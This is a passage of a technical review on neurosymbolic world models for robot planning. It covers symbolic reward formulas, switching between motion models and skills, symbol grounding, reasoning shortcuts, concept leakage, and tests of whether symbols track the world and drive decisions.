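A checker helps with a task that the system already has. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, use symbols to give a trained world model a new task. They start from DreamerV3, which learns to predict images and rewards and trains a policy on imagined sequences. DreamerV3's reward predictor is a network tied to the training task. Tamassia and colleagues replace it with a small network that estimates symbols s from the latent state z, and a formula that gives the reward r for each s:

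P(r | z) = Σₛ P(r | s) · P(s | z)

A new task needs only a new formula for P(r | s). In a grid where the agent has to reach the cell (x_g, y_g), the probability of a reward is

P(x = x_g | z) · P(y = y_g | z)

so moving the goal means changing two numbers.

The symbols describe only what the reward depends on. In the mazes, they include the agent's position but not the direction it faces, and in Sokoban, the boxes' positions but not the player's. The latent state holds the rest, whereas CGWM has to express everything it predicts in symbols.

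The researchers trained each model on one task, such as reaching the centre of the top-right room. They then moved the goal to the opposite room, or the box targets to the opposite side, and let the system plan without further learning. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. Harder tasks start further from the goal or, in Sokoban, involve more boxes. Each figure comes from nine attempts.

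| Environment | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid maze | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Large grid maze | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Small 3D maze | 78% | 100% | 67% |
| Large 3D maze | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The average is 75.6%. With a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, the same search averaged 79.3%, so most of the failures probably come from the search. It receives no reward until it reaches the goal, which it seldom does in the large mazes.

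Training a new policy inside the world model worked better. With the new formula, policies adapted almost immediately in all five environments. DreamerV3 had to learn the new reward from relabelled recordings, and adapted only in the small grid maze. In two of the other four environments, it had not reliably learned the original task either, so its failures there are weak evidence about transfer.

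### Rewards in the wrong place

The models in the table received the true symbols for every state in training. Models that received them only for certain states, such as the possible goal areas in the mazes, averaged 69.6%. Tamassia and colleagues warn that, with partial labels, the symbol network may learn to output one of the labelled places everywhere. If it decodes a corridor as the centre of the bottom-left room, the new formula gives a reward in the corridor. A policy trained in imagination would learn to go there, and its imagined success rate would be misleadingly high. They add a training term that discourages overconfident predictions, which reduces the risk but does not replace the missing labels.

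A formula can also produce a false reward even when the probability of each symbol is correct. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be at (1, 1) or (2, 2), and the goal is at (1, 2). The probability that x = 1 is 0.5, and so is the probability that y = 2. Multiplying them gives a probability of 0.25 that the agent is at the goal, although it cannot be there. The grid formula makes this error whenever the two coordinates are uncertain and dependent on each other given the latent state. Predicting both coordinates jointly would avoid the error, but would require one probability for every cell.

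The vocabulary also limits which tasks can be expressed. The maze symbols cannot express a task such as "stop facing north", even though the latent state must contain the agent's direction for it to plan its turns.

### Switching between models of motion

Unlike checking and scoring, switching changes how the continuous model predicts. A single smooth network has trouble where motion changes abruptly, such as when a sliding block passes the edge of a table and falls, because it tends to blend the two kinds of motion.

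Hernández Cano, Perroni-Scharf and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic World Models for Sequential Decision Making*, present SWMPO, which learns a separate neural model for each kind of motion, or mode. It first learns these models from existing recordings, without labels for the modes. In a new environment, it collects some data and builds a finite-state machine, a small diagram of modes with rules for moving between them. In general form:

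xₜ₊₁ = f_m(xₜ, aₜ), where m is the current mode

For a robot that moves on land and in water, the machine switches between the land model and the water model. A policy then trains on the combined model. The system uses non-visual measurements, so it does not have to find the modes in images.

If the machine picks the wrong mode, every prediction comes from the wrong network until it switches. For example, if the robot covers 10 cm per step on land and 4 cm in water, switching to the water network five steps late puts the predicted position 30 cm too far ahead. A policy trained on this model could learn to prefer a route through the water because the model underestimates how long it takes.

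Hernández Cano and colleagues score predicted modes by Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. This measure can penalize timing errors only slightly. If the true sequence alternates land, water, land, water, and the prediction is one step late throughout, nearly every step has the wrong mode, but the distance is only two. They report that SWMPO matches or outperforms earlier methods in their simulated environments, and say that it still needs more realistic tests.

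### Switching between skills

*Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) uses a single JEPA predictor and switches it between four primitives: reach, grasp, carry and release. A classifier picks the primitive from the instruction and the latent states of the current and goal images. The predictor computes the next latent state from the current one and the chosen primitive. Another network then produces the next 16 motor commands.

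The predictor does not receive the motor commands, so it forecasts what usually happened during that primitive in the demonstrations. This means no search can exploit its errors, but it cannot compare two ways of carrying a bowl or predict that a particular movement will fail.

A wrong primitive can easily go unnoticed. Lee derived the training labels from the gripper's commands, using "grasp" for ten steps after the gripper closes and then "carry" for as long as it stays closed. If the fingers close on nothing, the classifier may still output "carry", and the predictor may forecast an object in the hand.

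With two cameras, the system succeeded in 40% of 200 attempts at LIBERO's long tasks, and in 11 of 20 attempts at putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. With one camera, the overall rate was 10.5%. More frequent decisions also lowered success, from 40% with 15 commands per decision to 16% with two. Lee notes that other policies do better on these tasks. The study varied the cameras and the number of commands per decision, so it does not show how much the primitives contributed.

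For tasks with several stages, Lee proposes moving to the next stage when the latent distance to the current stage's goal image falls below a threshold τ. This turns "the stage is complete" into a predicate that a program can check. Let y be the true physical state and y_g the one in the goal image. Suppose any physical change moves the latent state by at least μ times its size, apart from an error of at most δ caused by lighting and other irrelevant differences. Passing the test then guarantees that

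‖y − y_g‖ < (τ + δ) / μ

In Lee's experiments, τ is about 2.3 if each of the 256 latent numbers has a standard deviation of 1. If we ignore δ and each centimetre of block movement changes the latent state by at least 0.5, the block is guaranteed to be within 4.6 cm of its target. If the change is only 0.1 per centimetre, the block is only guaranteed to be within 23 cm, which is too loose to be useful for a drawer 18 cm deep. If something hides the block, the latent state may not change at all when the block moves, so there is no guarantee. The experiments used one stage per task and never tested this rule.

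### When to choose this design over a symbolic planner

A symbolic planner needs the preconditions and effects of every skill, while a checker or a reward formula needs only a test of the outcome. This difference matters a lot when people can recognise success but know few rules for reaching it. For example, a person can define "the bottle is on the rack" without listing every way a bottle can tip or slide.

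This design also suits tasks with a lot of contact. Bilevel planning did badly in KinDER's environments with realistic contact, where it may miss movements such as pushing one object with another. A planner that uses a continuous model can consider such movements even if no symbolic operator describes them, although the model still has to predict the contact correctly.

The design works best when the symbolic part of the plan is short and the search starts near a good movement. Wang and colleagues' planner never succeeded at a task with a deformable object when it started from scratch, but succeeded 94% of the time when it started from the actions in the most similar recording.

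When C is on top of A, a score for on(A, B) doesn't help the planner choose to lift C, because on(A, B) stays false whether the gripper lifts C or waits. Adding a reward for clear(A) would help, but it requires a person to work out the first part of the plan by hand. For tasks with many such dependencies, writing the four block operators is less work than designing a progress score for every arrangement.

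## Testing what the symbols mean and how much they explain

A hybrid can reach its goals even if its symbol clear(A) has little to do with whether anything is on A. The mismatch may show up only when the task changes, or when someone reads the symbols to find out why the robot failed. Evaluating a finished hybrid therefore requires more than measuring its success rate.

### The symbol grounding problem

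Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the meaning of a symbol could belong to the system itself instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad's example is a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Looking up words leads only to other words, never to the things they refer to. STRIPS has the same problem, since it would find the same plans if someone replaced "clear" with "blue" in all its operators and facts.

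Harnad's answer was a hybrid in which neural networks learn categories from sensory input and symbols name those categories. He added that such a system would have no autonomous symbolic module, because what the symbols do would depend partly on the sensory categories behind them. Most of today's hybrids don't meet that condition. For example, a bilevel planner gets its truth values from measurements or images, but its symbolic search then handles the names much as STRIPS did.

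Researchers also disagree about whether a causal link from sensor to symbol is enough to give the symbol meaning. Suppose a lamp makes the top of block A bright whenever nothing covers it. A classifier for clear(A) trained in that room is causally linked to both the absence of anything on A and the brightness. The link alone does not settle which of the two the symbol is about, or whether the classifier is wrong if it labels an uncovered A as not clear when the lamp is off.

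Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, extend the question to neural networks. A language model computes with vectors instead of symbols, but it learns them from text, so they may be no better connected to the world than the words in the dictionary. Of the five senses of grounding they find in the literature, they consider referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for, central. In their view, this connection depends on the right causal history, which some language models may have acquired through training on human feedback, and a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. If they are right, the latent state of a JEPA isn't grounded merely because it comes from images.

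*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that these models might succeed just as well without referential grounding if its only role is to explain their success. An engineer can leave that dispute open and ask when a symbol is correct and under which changes it stays correct.

### Reasoning shortcuts

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) use a driving example to explain how training can attach the wrong meaning to a symbol. A network takes a dashcam image and outputs two facts, "pedestrian" and "red light". A fixed rule stops the car if either is true. The training labels indicate only whether the car should stop.

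| In the scene | Intended symbols | Swapped symbols | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | go |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Red light | red light | pedestrian | stop |
| Both | both | both | stop |

The swapped network gets every decision right, so nothing in training favours the intended one. More images would not help, because the table already contains every combination. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a solution that fits the training data as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

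The swap becomes harmful when the rule changes. Suppose an ambulance in an emergency may pass a red light if nobody is in the road. The swapped network would label a pedestrian as a red light, and the ambulance would drive on.

The swap is one of many shortcuts. Three of the four scenes require a stop, and the network can give each any of the three symbol patterns that lead to a stop. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every decision right, but 26 of them assign the wrong symbols to at least one scene. In general, a label shared by M combinations of concepts multiplies the number of solutions by Mᴹ.

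*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. If the only rule is that two digits add up to 3, a network can swap 1 and 2 and still satisfy it. Operators often break such symmetries. A robot fails to pick up block A if A is covered or if its hand is full, and a network that learns only from these failures could swap the two facts. But unstack(C, A) uncovers A and fills the hand. After this action, a network that had swapped the facts would label A as covered and the hand as empty, which contradicts the operator.

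Rules about time can be symmetric too. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which the agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door. The two items play the same role, so a network can swap their symbols without loss in this game. The swap may do harm when the symbols are reused in another game.

A network can also satisfy the rules vacuously, which *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats as a separate kind of shortcut. For example, an encoder can place the agent nowhere, which Andreoni and colleagues guarded against in CGWM.

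### What excludes shortcuts, and what it costs

Whether shortcuts exist depends on the rules, the training data, the loss and what the network can learn. Designers can change any of these, but each change has drawbacks.

| Measure | What it excludes | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | Every shortcut, if the labels cover all combinations | The number of combinations doubles with each true-or-false concept |
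| Label a few typical examples of each concept | As much as full labelling, if the concepts form separate clusters | Some concepts do not form clusters |
| Add rules or a second task | Solutions that break the new rule or fail the new task | Expert knowledge, or a second set of labels |
| Vary the training data | Solutions that fit only the old combinations | No help against a symmetry in the rules |
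| Reconstruct the image | Solutions that merge things that look different | A decoder, and swaps remain |
| Process each object separately | Solutions that mix up objects | Something has to find the objects first |

For the car, one could add the rule that a light is never red and green at once. When a pedestrian crosses on green, the swapped network mistakes the pedestrian for a red light, so it outputs both red and green and breaks the rule. But a network that detects a nonexistent pedestrian at every red light still satisfies the rule.

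Separate processing works better here. Suppose one network processes only the traffic light and another only the road. When neither shows a danger, the car goes, so both networks must output false. When only the light is red, the car must stop. The road network still outputs false, so the light network has to output true. The same argument determines the road network's outputs, which eliminates all 26 shortcuts. But in real traffic, this method requires bounding boxes around the lights and the people, and automatic detectors make mistakes.

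Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a network learns to read handwritten digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can get both right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding the products, 20 and 6, rules out this misreading, but with just these two pairs the network can still exchange 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, since neither addition nor multiplication depends on order. Marconato and colleagues overlook these exchanges when they write that the products leave only the correct reading. Their other remedy, adding the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, does work because it fixes 5, and then 4, 3 and 2.

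Such slips are a good reason to count shortcuts with a program. The tool countrss estimates their number before training, from the rules and the combinations in the data. If the number is zero, a theorem guarantees that a network that fits the labels perfectly has also learned the right concepts. The theorem assumes that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. It also assumes that, in the reasoning step, spreading probability over concepts that lead to different labels cannot make the predicted label more certain.

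In practice, however, none of the four measures that researchers had tested on BDD-OIA, a driving dataset, removed all the shortcuts, according to the overview's summary of the results. One of those measures was labelling the concepts.

Without concept labels, one can train several copies of the network and compare them. A method called bears trains 5 to 10 copies and pushes them to differ. If the copies agree on green lights but not on red ones, the task probably does not determine what "red light" means. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

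If a person can label some images afterwards, renaming the symbols fixes a swap but not a merger, in which one symbol covers two things.

Systems that learn both symbols and rules, such as STRIPS-WM, can have far more shortcuts, because a wrong symbol and a wrong rule can cancel out. Some of these shortcuts only change names. In a mild case, Xi and colleagues' block model, "pickup" puts a block down.

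### What a truth value of 0.63 can hide

A symbol can also carry information that its name doesn't mention. Suppose nothing is on A, and a network outputs 0.63 for clear(A) when B is on the left and 0.71 when B is on the right. Both values mean "probably clear". But a second network that takes them as input can learn to infer B's position from the difference, and a person inspecting the symbols would not notice.

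Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an image and then a label from the concepts. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c the concepts rounded to 0 or 1, ĉ the unrounded values, and H the remaining uncertainty about y, in bits. If y records which side B is on and both sides are equally likely, the rounded value of clear(A) leaves one bit of uncertainty and the unrounded value leaves none, so the unrounded value leaks one bit of information about B.

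*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that unrounded values carried much more information than the concepts themselves, even when the concepts were irrelevant to the task. The advantage of unrounded over rounded values grew with the number of random concepts in the model. Training the concept network before choosing a task did not fully prevent this leakage, nor did adding unnamed dimensions for the extra information or removing correlations between concepts.

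In a test with handwritten digits, the task is to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, such as "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". Both concepts are false for the other eight digits, so those digits all look the same after rounding. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that the unrounded values still preserve some of the structure of the images. A 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does, and a second network can use such differences.

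Forcing the values to 0 or 1 closes this channel. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls the result an ad hoc information bottleneck. Rounding makes 0.63 and 0.99 the same, so the planner can no longer tell a guess from a near certainty. Task success may also fall if the vocabulary lacks something the task needs. Rounding doesn't help against reasoning shortcuts either, because symbols with swapped meanings are still swapped after rounding.

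*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) takes a more favourable view of leakage and separates leaked information about other concepts from leaked information about the task. There is a case for tolerating some leakage when the concepts are incomplete, since something has to carry the missing information. In a hybrid, however, the latent state can carry it, and its contents aren't expected to match named concepts, so clear(A) can be a plain 0 or 1.

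The danger depends on what reads the values. A symbolic planner uses only true and false, but a learned network can pick up any pattern in the decimals. Inside-JEPA's channels feed a learned predictor, so they are much more exposed than the facts in a STRIPS state.

### Three claims about interpretability

People who call a hybrid interpretable may mean that a person can read its symbols, that the symbols track the world, or that its decisions depend on them. These are separate claims. IVNTR's predicate P2_1 guides the planner but is hard to read. A probe for a block's position in LeWorldModel is easy to read, but the planner never uses it. The swapped "red light" has a clear name and controls the car, but it does not match the world.

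To test whether a person can read a symbol, one can compare its values with labels that people give to images the system has not trained on. Accuracy alone can mislead. In the three-block scene, on(C, A) is true in 4 of 22 arrangements, so a symbol that is always false would be right 82% of the time if all arrangements were equally common. A confusion matrix, which counts how often each true concept receives each symbol, exposes this problem. It also exposes swapped symbols, as *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows for models whose task accuracy did not reveal them. A baseline, such as the random relation head that Resani and Shi used, also helps. For an invented predicate with no name, one can show people examples where it is true and examples where it is false, then ask them to predict its value in new images.

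**Does it track the world?** Held-out images usually come from the same room as the training images, so the symbol for clear(A) that really detects lamplight would pass the first test. The next one is to change the scene on purpose. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, distinguish four outcomes, which look like this for clear(A):

| Change to the scene | clear(A) stays the same | clear(A) changes |
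|---|---|---|
| Dim the lamp | correct | responds to appearance |
| Put C on A | misses the event | correct |

The two changes belong together. A symbol that never changes passes the lamp test perfectly.

Peper and colleagues also trained a world model with such changes. They shifted a simulated lunar lander in the image and required the latent state to shift to match. The model's predictions of the lander's physical state improved at every horizon. The effect was smaller on the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart.

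**Does the decision depend on the symbol?** This can be tested by changing the symbol, keeping the rest of the latent state fixed, and checking whether the action changes. A purely symbolic planner's decisions depend on its symbols by design. If clear(A) is wrongly true in the three-block scene, the planner skips unstack(C, A) and tries to lift A at once. In a hybrid where a network receives both the symbolic facts and the latent state, the network may get the same information from the latent state and ignore the symbol. The action then stays the same when the symbol changes, and an explanation that cites clear(A) is false even if clear(A) is correct.

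Flipping one fact at a time can give misleading results. Every block is in exactly one place, and the positions of the blocks determine whether a block is clear or the hand is empty. Changing any single fact in the block scene therefore produces an impossible state, and a network's response to an impossible state is little evidence of how it normally behaves. It is better to change a consistent group of facts together, such as the five that unstack(C, A) changes.

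Checking for leakage also requires a change to a symbol's value that is too small to change its meaning. Changing clear(A) from 0.63 to 0 alters both its meaning and any information about B encoded in the exact value. A change to 0.71 alters any such information and, at most, the confidence that A is clear. If that small change sends the gripper to the other side of the table, the network is using information that the symbol's name doesn't cover.

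### When the symbol is right but the prediction is wrong

These tests start from real images, whereas a planner often works from predicted states. Peper and colleagues make the link between the two part of their definition of a physically interpretable world model. If ν reads the physical state from a latent state z, and dyn is the learned prediction, then

ν(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(ν(z))

The test requires that predicting and then reading give the same result as reading and then applying the true physics. A hybrid with trusted operators can run a version of this test without labels, using the same step-by-step check as bilevel planning.

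*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that trained world models can fail badly here. Its three-stage audit first checks that a simple readout can recover a quantity, such as the speed of a simulated cheetah's body, from real images. It then checks that the readout can detect how changing the motor commands alters that quantity in the real outcome. If both checks succeed, and only then, it applies the readout to the outcome the model predicts five steps ahead for the same commands.

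The scores are R² values, where 1 is perfect. In the last two columns, a score of 0 means the predictions are as accurate as assuming that the change in commands has no effect.

| Task and model | Quantity, real images | Effect, real outcome | Effect, predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 versions) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
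| Spinning an object with a finger, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On the cheetah task, LeWorldModel's predicted effects were much worse than predicting no effect. The readout was weak even on real outcomes, but that can't explain scores so far below zero. PreJEPA, which uses a pretrained image network, mostly underestimated the effects. On the finger task, the same model gave different results when trained from different random starts.

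The cheetah errors show that good average accuracy can hide a failure in the one quantity a symbol describes. The predicted change in the whole latent state had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 with the real change, where 1 means the same direction. On a coarser test of prediction, LeWorldModel had less than half the error of TD-MPC2, a model trained with rewards. But a cosine of 0.87 still leaves a sideways error about half as large as the predicted change. The part of the change that concerned speed was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large, and its direction was nearly unrelated to the real one.

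The study covers two tasks with one quantity each, and Vakalis did not test whether these errors make plans fail. The design is still worth copying for symbols. From the same starting scene, the tester runs unstack(C, A) and "wait" on the robot and in the model, and scores only the facts that differ between the two actions. Scoring all 16 facts would be too lenient, because a model that predicts no change gets 11 of them right after unstack(C, A).

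*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes a broader comparison that tests models on altered actions, changes to objects, hidden changes and delayed effects that were absent from training. It says the case for explicit objects or causes would be overstated if a single undivided network did equally well with the same computing budget. The same standard would be fair for hybrids.

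### States that no symbol describes

A vocabulary can pass all these tests and still lack a symbol for what is in front of the camera. If a robot drops a mug halfway between place 3 and place 4, a classifier that must choose a place will pick one of them, and the planner will send the gripper to an empty spot. STRIPS-WM never recovered from such misplaced objects. The guarantees in the theory of reasoning shortcuts do not cover this case, because they assume that the concepts contain everything needed to determine the label.

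How the symbols are read affects whether errors are detected. If each fact has its own output, the outputs may put the mug in no place and in no hand, which is impossible under the rules and so signals an error. If the outputs for the places must add up to 1, one place always comes out as the most likely, and an error may go unnoticed.

A common way to detect unfamiliar states is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. Vakalis found that this works best in familiar conditions, where it is least needed. For PreJEPA, disagreement had a rank correlation with the actual error of 0.68 when the actions resembled those of a trained policy, but 0.03 when they were random. Adding a measure of distance from the training data helped with PreJEPA, but the same formula made the ranking slightly worse for two other kinds of model. A designer should therefore test any such detector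 on the robot's own misplaced objects, and measure how often it misses one and how often it stops the robot for no reason.

Once the system has detected such a state, a designer can add a predicate such as misplaced(x) and a skill for picking up objects from anywhere. This works for failures that somebody expected. Alternatively, the system can keep the latent state and let a continuous planner handle what the symbols leave out. Zhao and colleagues' planner does something similar without symbols. After a fixed number of rounds, it switches from its route-planning latent space to the detailed one, because states that match in the first can still differ in ways that matter for finishing the task. A hybrid could switch in the same way to nudge the mug into place 3 before returning to its operators.

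### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are right, but the explanations are wrong | Swapped or merged symbols | Confusion matrix on held-out labels; comparison of several trained copies |
| No rule is ever broken, and one predicate is never true | Rules satisfied by making them empty | Count how often each predicate is true |
| Success drops when truth values become 0 or 1 | Leakage, or a planner that relied on the uncertainty | Change a value without crossing the threshold |
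| Symbols fail in a new room | The symbol follows lighting or background | Change only the appearance, then only the fact |
| Facts are right in images but wrong in predictions | The predictor gets the effect of the action wrong | Compare two actions from the same start, scoring only the facts that differ |
| Changing a symbol does not change the action | The network uses the latent state instead | Change a consistent group of facts with the latent state fixed |
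| The robot repeats an action that cannot work | The state is outside the vocabulary | Put objects between the named places and count the alarms |
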